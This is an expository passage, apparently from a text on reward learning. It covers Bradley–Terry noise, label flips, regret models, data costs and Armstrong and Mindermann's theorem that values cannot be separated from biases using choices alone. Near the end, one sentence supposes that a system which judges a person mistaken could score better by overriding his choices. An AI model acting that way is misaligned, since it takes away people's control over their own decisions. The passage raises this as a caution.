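An annotator who errs as the Bradley–Terry model assumes will make more mistakes when two answers are closer in reward, so we can infer the difference in reward from her error rate. If she chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, as in the earlier example, that implies rewards such as 2, 1 and 0. If the rewards were 10, 1 and 0, she would choose A over B 99.99% of the time. An annotator who never erred would make the same choices in both cases, so we couldn't tell from her choices which set of rewards was right.

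If she chose A over C only 73% of the time, instead of the 88% the model predicts from these gaps, either her errors do not follow the model or no single reward function describes her choices.

Error rates also solve the problem of the kidney patients. Suppose one patient leads another by one unit of expected life and two units of need. In a second pair, the leads are two units and one. An error-free judge would choose the leading patient in both pairs. If a noisy judge does so 88% of the time in the first pair and 92% in the second, the gaps are about 2 and 2.5, which gives two equations:

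w(life) + 2w(need) = 2

2w(life) + w(need) = 2.5

The solution is a weight of 1 for life and 0.5 for need. Ge and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that a highly structured noise model adds information to each answer.

That information comes from the assumption, though, which can be wrong in an important way. An error rate measures how reliably a person can tell which option is better, but the Bradley–Terry model treats it as a measure of how much better that option is. Nearly every annotator will prefer an answer that names the right president to one that names the wrong president, even if little depends on it. The same annotators may divide evenly over what to tell a dying man's daughter, because strong considerations support both answers. The model would assign a large gap to the first pair and no gap to the second, but that doesn't mean naming the right president matters more.

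### Choices under uncertainty

Judges can also reveal the size of their preferences without making any errors, if they have to act before they know the facts. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of an emergency-room doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one. Treating someone who isn't costs c, and failing to treat someone who is costs 1 − c. (Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so they can be made to add up to 1.)

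Treating has an expected cost of c(1 − q), and not treating has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. Treating is at least as good when

c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q

which simplifies to q ≥ c. The doctor's threshold for treatment is therefore the cost that an observer wants to know. A doctor who treats patients at a risk of 10% but not below it considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

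If every test were conclusive, q would always be 0 or 1, and doctors with quite different values would make the same decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm could then reliably determine c, however many decisions it observed. They give similar examples from public health and criminal law. A decision about whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test result reveals how someone weighs freedom of movement against public health. If the traveller had tested negative on a perfectly accurate test, nobody would quarantine them, so the decision would reveal nothing about those values.

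They also calculate how many decisions an observer needs. To estimate c to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p is the density of cases near the threshold. If patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1, and about 74 decisions will locate the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, the number rises to about 740. Laidlaw and Russell show that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

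The result still holds for some kinds of imperfect judge. For example, a hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which information the doctor uses, the same number of decisions is enough. If the observer must work that out too, the number needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the proof requires further assumptions.

The analysis assumes that both the doctor and the observer know the true probabilities. A doctor who overestimates the risk of heart attacks will seem more afraid of missing one than she is, and observing more of her decisions would not correct this systematic error. The assumption is natural in a field with good statistics, but much less so in the case of the dying father, where nobody can reliably estimate the chance that the news would harm him, and where the daughter is unsure about what matters as well as what will happen.

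### Reward scale and noise

The usual Bradley–Terry formula sets the judge's level of noise to 1. With the noise level β written out, the formula is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / β))

Doubling every reward has the same effect on these probabilities as halving β. An annotator who chooses A 88% of the time may have a strong preference and be careless, or a weak preference and be careful. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish the two, and the exact results of Skalse and colleagues for noisy judges depend on knowing β in advance.

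This hardly matters for one annotator whose noise never varies, since rescaling her rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. In RLHF, larger rewards would count for more against the penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, but developers can adjust the penalty. When the noise does vary, for example because an annotator reads medical answers closely and skims poems, the reward gaps between medical answers will look larger than those between poems, even if she cares about both equally.

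*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that a learner cannot determine both the reward and the noise from comparisons alone in a model where each response has its own average reward and standard deviation. Multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

The paper's solution is to add data on how often each response clears two fixed thresholds. Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1. If a response counts as good in 50% of judgments and as at least acceptable in 84%, its reward has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the second figure is 69%, the standard deviation is 2. This fixes the scale, but only if "acceptable" and "good" mean the same thing on every prompt and to every annotator.

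### Labels flipped at random

Annotators can also make random errors of a kind that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe. In the model, nobody errs often when one answer is much better. But people also click the wrong button or misread the instructions, and these mistakes can happen on any pair. Suppose they reverse 10% of all labels, whatever the answers are. If annotators truly prefer A with probability p, the share of labels that favour A is

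0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If 10% of judgments are flipped at random, a true rate of 99% becomes 89%, and the inferred reward gap falls from 4.6 to 2.1. A true rate of 60% becomes 58%, and the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.32. The majority still favours the same answer in both cases, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. But the first gap is now only 6.5 times as large as the second, down from 11 times. Larger gaps shrink even more, because no recorded rate can exceed 90%, which corresponds to a gap of 2.2. The data would barely distinguish an answer that is somewhat worse from one that is catastrophically worse.

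This can change what a system learns to do. Suppose it can either always give a standard answer or use a riskier style that is slightly better 90% of the time (by the gap of 0.41) and much worse 10% of the time (by the gap of 4.6). The riskier style averages about 0.09 below the standard answer with the true gaps, but about 0.08 above it with the gaps inferred from the flipped labels, so training on the inferred gaps would favour the riskier style.

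The mistake is hard to notice from the data. With 10% of labels flipped, the two true rates of 73% both become 68%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those rates would predict 83% for A over C, but the recorded rate would be 80%. Detecting a difference this small would take well over a thousand comparisons of each pair. A developer who knew the flip rate could correct for it, but it isn't recorded with the labels.

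### Summed reward or regret

So far the judge has compared the rewards of two options. When people judge a stretch of behaviour that is still going on, it is less clear what they are comparing. Most methods assume that they add up the reward collected during the stretch. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, which they call regret. In a task without chance events,

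regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end))

where V of a state is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from there on.

Knox and colleagues give the example of two driving clips. In the first, a car speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't yet hit it. In the second, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has the lower regret because the driver did as well as possible from a bad starting position. They expect most people to prefer the second.

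The two assumptions also differ in what they allow a learner to recover. Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons determine the best policies, even when the choices contain no errors. Regret is zero when every action in a stretch is optimal and positive otherwise, so the stretches at the top of the ranking are exactly the optimal ones. Together, they contain every optimal action in every state. Any reward function that reproduces the ranking must have the same stretches at the top, and so the same best policies. In the gambling example, a judge who chooses by regret prefers the gamble whenever it was the better bet, even when it loses, so the choices do show whether the win is worth more than 10.

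If people choose by summed reward, this guarantee fails in several situations. One is the gamble with an error-free judge. Another arises even with noisy judges, when the length of a task depends on what the system does. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no comparison between stretches of equal length, but the robot now gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. An added constant doesn't affect the choice between answers to one prompt, but it can reverse which behavior is best in a longer task.

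To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a van drives across a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and most moves cost a small amount. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the game, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

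The regret model predicted these preferences better, with a test loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the choice a person made. The regret model typically assigned 57% to that choice, the summed-reward model 54%, and guessing 50%. With little training data, rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often. With larger training sets both models succeeded, though the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model.

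This is decent evidence that people look beyond the reward collected so far, but neither model predicted individual choices well. The researchers had also taught the participants the reward function. The regret model assumes that people recognise the best course of action when they see it, which is plausible for driving a van on a grid but doubtful for a hard moral case.

Regret and summed reward predict the same choices when annotators compare two chatbot answers to the same prompt and the conversation ends there. Both answers have the same starting point, and no later turns follow. The predictions can differ when annotators judge part of a longer conversation. For example, an answer that asks the daughter a question may achieve little by itself but make a much better second answer possible.

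### The cost in data

The results on identifiability assume unlimited data. In practice, the number of comparisons a developer needs depends on the aim. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, the majority of 11 independent judgments favours A with 95% probability. If the reward gap is only 0.1, they choose A 52.5% of the time, and reaching the same probability takes about 1,100 judgments.

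The size of a gap is easiest to measure when judgments split evenly, which is also when it is hardest to tell which option is better. With 400 judgments, the gap can be estimated to within about 0.2 for an evenly split pair, but only to within about 1 for a pair with a 99% majority, because the estimate then depends on around four dissenting answers. Matching the precision of the evenly split pair would take about 10,000 judgments. This is the statistical side of the problem that Boerstler and colleagues raised about close calls.

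Ge and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee accurate predictions from a reasonable number of comparisons if the options in each pair are nearly tied, because each answer is then almost a coin toss. Learning becomes efficient if the pairs are well spread out.

Recovering the weights also becomes efficient if the learner chooses the questions. With error-free answers, the learner can ask about a pair that divides the remaining possible weights roughly in half, discard the half that the answer rules out, and repeat. Halving the permitted error then takes only about one more question per feature. With noisy answers, the learner asks each question many times and follows the majority. A vote that is too close to call is also useful, because it means the true weights must lie near the dividing line. The learner must be able to construct whatever pair it needs, which is easy for fictional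 kidney patients and harder for pieces of text.

#### Near-unanimous choices

Large majorities cause a different problem when a reward model predicts preferences for pairs that nobody compared. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) examines how much a small change in one preference can alter another. Suppose annotators have compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing A over C are the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C.

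If annotators choose B over C only 2% of the time and A over B 98.01% of the time, the model predicts an even split between A and C. If they instead choose A over B 99.99% of the time, it predicts that they will choose A over C 99.5% of the time. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) Raising the rate for A over B by two percentage points therefore raises the predicted rate for A over C by almost fifty. Even if annotators chose A over B in all of 100 judgments, we could not tell which of the two rates is right, because a true rate of 98% produces a unanimous result 13% of the time.

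Random flips make this worse. If mistaken clicks reverse just 1% of labels, the prediction of 99.5% falls to 75%.

Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether language models show the same sensitivity. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of the training examples, the second beat a third at a rate the researchers varied, and no example compared the first with the third. As this rate changed, the trained models' preferences shifted abruptly from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Some jumps occurred where the theory didn't predict them, so the experiment supports the general warning better than it supports the formula. The researchers suspect that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training caused the mismatch.

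There seems to be a trade-off between modelling very strong preferences accurately and keeping predictions stable. Asking annotators to rank three or more options at once makes predictions more stable, but it also makes each judgment more expensive.

#### Returns from more comparisons

The cost looks different if the aim is to improve a system's responses and not to measure every gap. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true reward a developer can gain from M comparisons. Their answer is that the gain grows roughly as

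√(min(log M, K))

where K measures how far training moves the system from its original behaviour. The reasoning starts from a simple model in which the rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution. M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as √(log n). The developer cannot do better than finding the best response among those compared.

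This limit is the same whether or not the labels contain Bradley–Terry errors. Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get within a constant factor of it despite the errors, by scoring each response by the share of its comparisons it wins. The errors in these shares average out as the number of comparisons grows. More noise reduces the guaranteed gain but doesn't change how it grows with M.

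The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. They had this model score responses to 1,000 prompts and derived up to 300,000 comparisons from the scores. They then trained much smaller reward models on the comparisons, used these models to select responses to new prompts, and checked the selections against the large model's scores. In the noisy runs, they drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model, so 33.6% of the labels contradicted the large model's own ranking.

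Even with a third of the labels wrong, the best gain followed the predicted curve closely. The curve explained about 95–96% of the variation in the noisy runs, compared with 97–99% in the error-free ones. A plain logarithm fitted the noisy results about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain, but a straight line explained only about half of the variation. Returns diminish steeply, since doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would raise √(log M) by less than 3%.

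Based on this formula, Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in proportion to log M during training. If the system moves less than that, the developer misses improvements that the data could support. Moving further risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

These experiments show that reward learning can succeed despite a very high error rate, but the errors were of the kind most favorable to the learning algorithm. The researchers used no human labels and drew each error independently from the same model of choice that the algorithm assumed.

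## Why systematic errors cannot be separated from values by choices alone

The results in the previous section require the observer to know how people turn rewards into choices. For example, the observer knows that annotators err as the Bradley–Terry model describes, or that doctors treat a patient whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Without some such assumption, the observer can learn nothing about the reward from choices, even with unlimited data.

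Suppose a man eats cake every evening and says every morning that he regrets it. He may value his health but have little willpower at night, or he may love cake and say what he thinks his doctor wants to hear. Watching him for another year won't show which is true, because both explanations predict that he will keep eating cake and saying he regrets it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that the same problem arises for any agent's behavior.

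### A reward and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. One half is a reward function R. The other is a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns the person's policy π. The planner therefore contains all of the person's skill, biases and lapses. A pair fits the person if

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer knows all of π, including what the man would do in situations that have never come up, so the observer can learn nothing more by watching him.

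The Bradley–Terry model is a planner in this sense, since it turns rewards into probabilities of choosing each option. Reward learning usually fixes the planner and infers R from π. If the planner is unknown too, every reward function fits π. To prove this, take any R and let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. The man might care only about collecting stamps and have a planner that turns a love of stamps into eating cake. That explanation is absurd, but nothing he does rules it out. His behaviour hardly restricts the planner either, because it rules out only planners that can't produce π from any reward function.

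This ambiguity is worse than those in the previous section, because swapping health for stamps changes the best policy, while adding a constant to every reward does not. Watching someone in more environments can remove some ambiguities but not this one, because a planner can match the person's behavior exactly in each new environment. Armstrong and Mindermann see the result as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be without further assumptions.

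### Four readings of the cake eater

Armstrong and Mindermann identify three degenerate pairs that fit any behaviour. Here they are for the cake eater, with the everyday reading for comparison.

| Reading | What he values | How he chooses | What would help him |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference | Nothing: every action has reward 0 | He follows a fixed routine, whatever the rewards | Nothing in particular |
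| Perfect pursuit | Whatever he does: reward 1 for eating cake at night and voicing regret in the morning, 0 for anything else | He always takes the action with the highest reward | More cake |
| Perfect self-defeat | The opposite: reward −1 for everything he does, 0 for anything else | He always takes the action with the lowest reward | Stopping him |
| Everyday reading | His health, and to a lesser degree the taste of cake | He plans sensibly but gives in at night | Keeping cake out of the house |

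All four readings make identical predictions, so a shop that only needs to know how much cake to stock could use any of them. But they imply different actions for a system acting on the man's behalf. Under both perfect self-defeat and the everyday reading, the system should take the cake away, but under perfect self-defeat it should also stop him from brushing his teeth and going to work.

### Half of the greatest possible loss

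A system that can't tell which reading is right could try to hedge. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on how well this can work for systems that receive false reward signals, such as a household robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the limit to people, whose behaviour is a distorted signal of what would be best for them.

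The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the system acts for t evenings. For any reward function R, the opposite function 1 − R fits the man's behaviour equally well. If the system's policy earns a total of G under R, it earns t − G under the opposite. Let M be the highest total that any policy could earn under R, and m the lowest. The best possible total under the opposite function is then t − m. Compared with the best policy in each case, the system loses

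M − G under R

(t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under the opposite

These losses add up to M − m whatever the system does, so at least one of them must be half of M − m or more. If R is the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, M − m is also the largest loss any policy could have. The loss is a form of regret, which is why the result is called the half-maximal regret bound.

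For example, suppose an evening with cake is worth 1 to the man and an evening without it is worth 0, or the reverse. Over 10 evenings, a system that serves cake on 4 loses 6 if he wants cake and 4 if he doesn't. Serving it on 5 limits the loss to 5 in either case, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

The bound applies only if every distortion is possible. Everitt and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the signal is correct in certain safe situations and wrong in at most a fixed number of others. A developer could similarly assume that annotators judge some kinds of question correctly, but couldn't tell from the labels which kinds.

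### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When many theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that applying this rule here counts against the everyday reading, even though the stamp-collecting explanation looks needlessly complicated.

They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Suppose the shortest program for the man's whole policy takes 10,000 bits. Any pair that fits his policy needs at least about that many, because adding a short instruction ("apply the planner to the reward") to the pair's program produces the policy. The degenerate pairs need little more than this minimum. Indifference, for instance, takes the 10,000 bits plus an instruction to ignore the reward and follow the policy. The three degenerate pairs are therefore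 among the simplest explanations of his behavior.

The everyday reading probably takes more information to specify, because it has to include what counts as a lapse and how strong each bias is, and the policy alone doesn't contain that. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers had this effect, apparently more strongly for chocolate than for wine. An account of people's real preferences would have to include the size of each distortion. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, since nobody can measure the complexity of a reasonable reading without first having one. If they are right, Occam's razor counts heavily against the everyday reading. Its standard formal version halves an explanation's prior probability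 for every extra bit, so a reading that is 100 bits longer starts out about 10³⁰ times less likely.

Another part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse both halves of the everyday reading, the man values illness and plans in a way that works against his values. The two reversals cancel, so his behaviour stays the same. The reversed reading is about as simple as the original, because reversing something takes only a short instruction.

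This argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the everyday reading is a single character and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a reward take little code. Even in those languages, a reversal that adds ten bits shifts the odds by a factor of about 1,000, so the choice of language could determine whether the man's reward or its opposite is favored. But anyone who picked a language for that purpose would be assuming something about what people value.

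Other measures of simplicity don't seem to work better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if we count a program's running time as well as its length, the pair that treats the person as indifferent is still among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would probably not exclude mixtures of them, such as a man who is indifferent in some situations and in others perfectly pursues the goal of doing whatever he does.

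### Assuming that people are nearly rational

To tell values from errors, an observer needs an assumption about what people value, or what counts as a mistake, that behaviour alone can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. The most common one is that people choose well, apart from some noise. It rules out the possibilities that people are indifferent or that they always defeat their own aims. It is sensible for many everyday tasks, such as crossing a road, where people usually want to reach the other side.

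Assuming that the man is nearly rational doesn't rule out that he pursues his values perfectly. That reading fits the assumption best because it implies that he never makes a mistake. To exclude it, the observer must also restrict what people can value, for example by assuming that the man cares about taste and health and not about the act of eating cake at nine o'clock. Even then, a nearly rational man who eats cake every evening must like it more than he minds the consequences. The assumption therefore favors explanations without the systematic errors that the observer wants to find.

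A weaker assumption is that people choose well once they have had time to learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before finding out that they like thrillers. The paper considers two kinds of learner. With the first, the learner's average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one, but no method can reliably recover the rewards. With the second, the learner's estimates approach the true rewards, and the learner chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. An observer who knows the noise level can then gradually recover the rewards, up to an added constant, from how often the learner chooses each option.

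This could apply to some of the kidney-study participants whose judgments changed between sessions, if they were learning. But both versions assume that learners end up knowing what is best for them, which implies that a man who has eaten cake for twenty years has learned that he should eat it.

### Learning biases where the reward is known

If an observer already knows what someone wants in one task, the person's mistakes there show how the person plans. The observer can then use that knowledge to infer the reward in other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated people who moved through small mazes with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some were short-sighted, for example, or overconfident about where their moves would take them.

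The researchers used a neural network to model the planner. In the first method, they trained it on 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the simulated people's moves in 1,000 other mazes. The second method used no known rewards and assumed that people are close to rational. The network began as an imitation of a perfect planner, then adjusted to the observed moves while the algorithm inferred the rewards. The researchers scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

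| How the algorithm modelled the simulated people | Average share of possible reward |
| --- | --- |
| Learned from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned from a nearly rational starting point | 86.4% |
| Assumed to be rational with noise | 79.7% |
| Assumed to be perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Learned with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The version in the last row predicted behaviour best. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, it predicted 72% of moves in new mazes, compared with 62–64% for the two methods at the top of the table, yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. An exact mathematical planner showed the opposite pattern, predicting only 26% of moves but recovering rewards that earned 98% of the maximum. (Many squares had several equally good moves, which makes moves hard to predict.)

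The exact planner also outperformed the learned ones by about ten percentage points when the simulated person was perfectly rational. But when the person was rational with noise, the exact planner's score fell to 9%. Shah and colleagues, who used no human data, conclude that the learned planners' flexibility helped but that the networks' inaccuracy hurt more, at least in 2019.

A developer could similarly measure how often annotators prefer a longer answer that is wrong on factual questions, such as who the South African president is, then correct for the same bias on the question about the dying father. This assumes that annotators value only accuracy on the factual questions, and that their bias is equally strong on both kinds of question. Shah and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, since people may have different habits for different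 kinds of task. Detail may also be worth more to the daughter than to someone checking a name.

### Modelling particular biases

Observers can also use what psychologists know about specific biases. One of the best-studied is hyperbolic discounting, in which people give a reward that is d days away a weight of, say, 1/(1 + d). Suppose eating cake gives the man 6 units of pleasure at once and does 10 units of harm to his health a day later. A day in advance, the pleasure is worth 6/2 = 3 to him and the harm counts for 10/3, or about 3.3, so he plans to skip the cake. When the evening comes, the pleasure is worth 6 and the harm counts for 10/2 = 5, so he eats it. With this discounting, a single reward function explains both his plan and his lapse.

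*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents an algorithm that infers preferences, false beliefs and discounting together. In one test, a simulated person went to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that didn't pass the donut shop. A standard model infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The new algorithm gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because temptation could explain the donut shop visits and the detour looked like an attempt to avoid it.

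Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people to judge the same evidence, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. That resembles the algorithm's answer, but it's also close to an even split. In a related test, the most common explanations people gave for odd routes included false beliefs, such as thinking a closed shop was open. Evans and colleagues used human judgments as the standard because nobody knew the simulated person's true preference, and they called for a better standard.

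The normative assumption is that the undiscounted reward is what the person really values. Under this assumption, the man's view the day before counts as his preference, and his view in the evening counts as temptation. Many people would accept this for cake or cigarettes, but it's less obvious for someone who always plans to work through the weekend and then spends it with friends.

Even if everyone accepted the assumption and the observer knew the bias exactly, the reward might remain undetermined. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a gym. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from what someone does.) Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefit 30. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan to buy and exercise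 is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so it beats going home, which is worth 0. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home looks better. Someone who doesn't foresee this will buy the membership and not use it.

A second person enjoys buying the membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it, so buying is again worth 1 and exercising −1. If both people choose with ordinary Bradley–Terry noise, each buys the membership 73% of the time and then exercises 27% of the time, so even unlimited observation of these choices couldn't distinguish them. Yet someone who wanted to help them overcome their discounting should get the first to exercise and leave the second alone. Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps.

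Known biases can also help an observer infer rewards. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so the choice reveals nothing about those rewards. An optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows the person is optimistic can tell which reward is larger. Without knowing that, the observer couldn't draw this conclusion.

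### Asking people about their mistakes

The theorem also covers the cake eater's statement that he regrets eating cake, because speaking is behaviour and his policy includes what he says. An observer therefore can't settle what he values just by believing him. Under the perfect-pursuit reading, he values saying that he regrets the cake as much as he values eating it.

Believing him therefore requires assuming that people's statements about their mistakes are evidence of what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann list reasons for caution. The order of questions can change how people describe their own values, and people tend to overlook their own biases. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974), participants disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. People from different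 cultures also explain the same behaviour differently.

These findings show that self-assessment is unreliable, but it is still useful if we have reason to think it is usually right. Deciding which statements to believe when they conflict is harder. One possible approach is to give more weight to judgments people make after reflection.

Another suggestion is to study a person's internal reasoning as well as their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are opposites in this hand, and either could explain her choice. If an observer could see that she estimated her chances from the cards, she probably wanted the money. If she instead judged from Bob's confident manner that she would lose, she probably wanted to flatter him. But to draw these conclusions,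 the observer must already know which process in her brain represents her chance of winning.

### How wrong a model of choice can be

Every reply so far relies on a model of the planner, and that model will be somewhat wrong. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. The practical question is how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

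Some errors are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study an observer who assumes that people are rational with noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model. They prove that this observer will still identify the best policies, whatever the exact pattern of people's mistakes, if people take every action at least occasionally and take the best ones most often. But an observer who assumes perfect rationality can't rely on the inferred reward if that assumption is wrong in any way.

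This result distinguishes random from systematic error fairly precisely. If skipping cake was better for the man and he ate it on 40% of evenings, the observer would correctly infer that he should skip it, but at 60% the observer would infer that he should eat it. The guarantee also covers only the environment where the observer watched the person act, so it doesn't help in the earlier example of labels flipped at random, where annotators compared outcomes but the system had to choose between gambles. To rank all policies correctly, and not just find the best ones, the observer's model must be right about everything except the level of noise.

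Other errors are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate found that the observer must know exactly how fast the person discounts future rewards and what the person's actions lead to. Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), showed that, contrary to their expectation, being nearly right about these things doesn't guarantee a nearly right answer. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. An arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

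Potential shaping, described in the previous section, shows how this can happen. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the rewards never changes the person's behaviour, so the data put no limit on how large Φ may be. But the additions cancel only if the observer uses the person's discount factor. If the person's γ is 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98, each arrival in s′ leaves a remainder of 0.01 × Φ(s′). When Φ(s′) is 1,000, the remainder is 10, which may outweigh all the other rewards.

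Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny difference in behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. Someone who eats cake on 50.1% of evenings seems to like it very slightly, with a reward gap of 0.004, while someone who eats it on 49.9% seems to dislike it by the same amount. Skalse and Abate's scale ignores the size of rewards, so it treats these two people as complete opposites. Choosing wrongly for someone who is almost indifferent does little harm, but it does more if the person cares a great deal and chooses almost at random, which would look the same.

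These are all worst cases. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid them, as long as the true one isn't ruled out. Discounting is also irrelevant when an annotator compares two answers and the conversation ends there. But a similar danger exists in that setting, because an observer may wrongly assume that the annotator noticed every option.

### What the theorem does not show

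Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out inferring values from behaviour with no assumptions about the planner or the reward. It doesn't show that people have no values, or that inference with good assumptions must fail. People regularly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A learning algorithm could in principle use the same assumptions.

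Even good assumptions carry a risk if the system can influence the person. Once a system infers that the cake eater is making a mistake, it can score better by overriding his choices than by respecting them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework does not yet include self-determination, so someone would have to build it into the reward.

Some normative assumptions are easy to accept. If annotators favour whichever answer appears first on the screen, almost everyone would call that an error, because an answer's position has no value to anyone. The case of the dying father is harder, because an annotator who keeps choosing the gentler answer may be showing kindness or avoiding an uncomfortable truth. People who agree on every choice she made may still disagree about which it is.

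## What is learned when no reward function fits the choices

The cake eater's behaviour fitted too many reward functions. But once a developer settles on one model of choice, such as the Bradley–Terry model, there may be no reward function that fits people's choices. Training will still produce a reward model that looks like any other. The rewards it assigns will depend partly on what people value and partly on which pairs the developer asked them to compare.

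### The cycle test

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their rewards. Around a cycle of comparisons, those differences cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

If a Bradley–Terry reward exists, the log odds must sum to zero around every cycle of compared options. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that the converse also holds, as long as the comparisons connect all the options and no choice is unanimous. Xing constructs the reward by giving option C a reward of 0 and every other option the sum of the log odds along any chain of comparisons from it to C. Every chain gives the same total, because two chains with different totals would together contain a cycle with a nonzero sum, which the condition rules out.

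*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares this condition to currency exchange. If every currency has a single value, someone who changes dollars into euros, euros into yen and yen back into dollars ends up with the original amount, ignoring fees. If they make a profit, no set of values fits the exchange rates. The odds of choosing one option over another work like an exchange rate, and taking logarithms turns multiplying the odds into addition.

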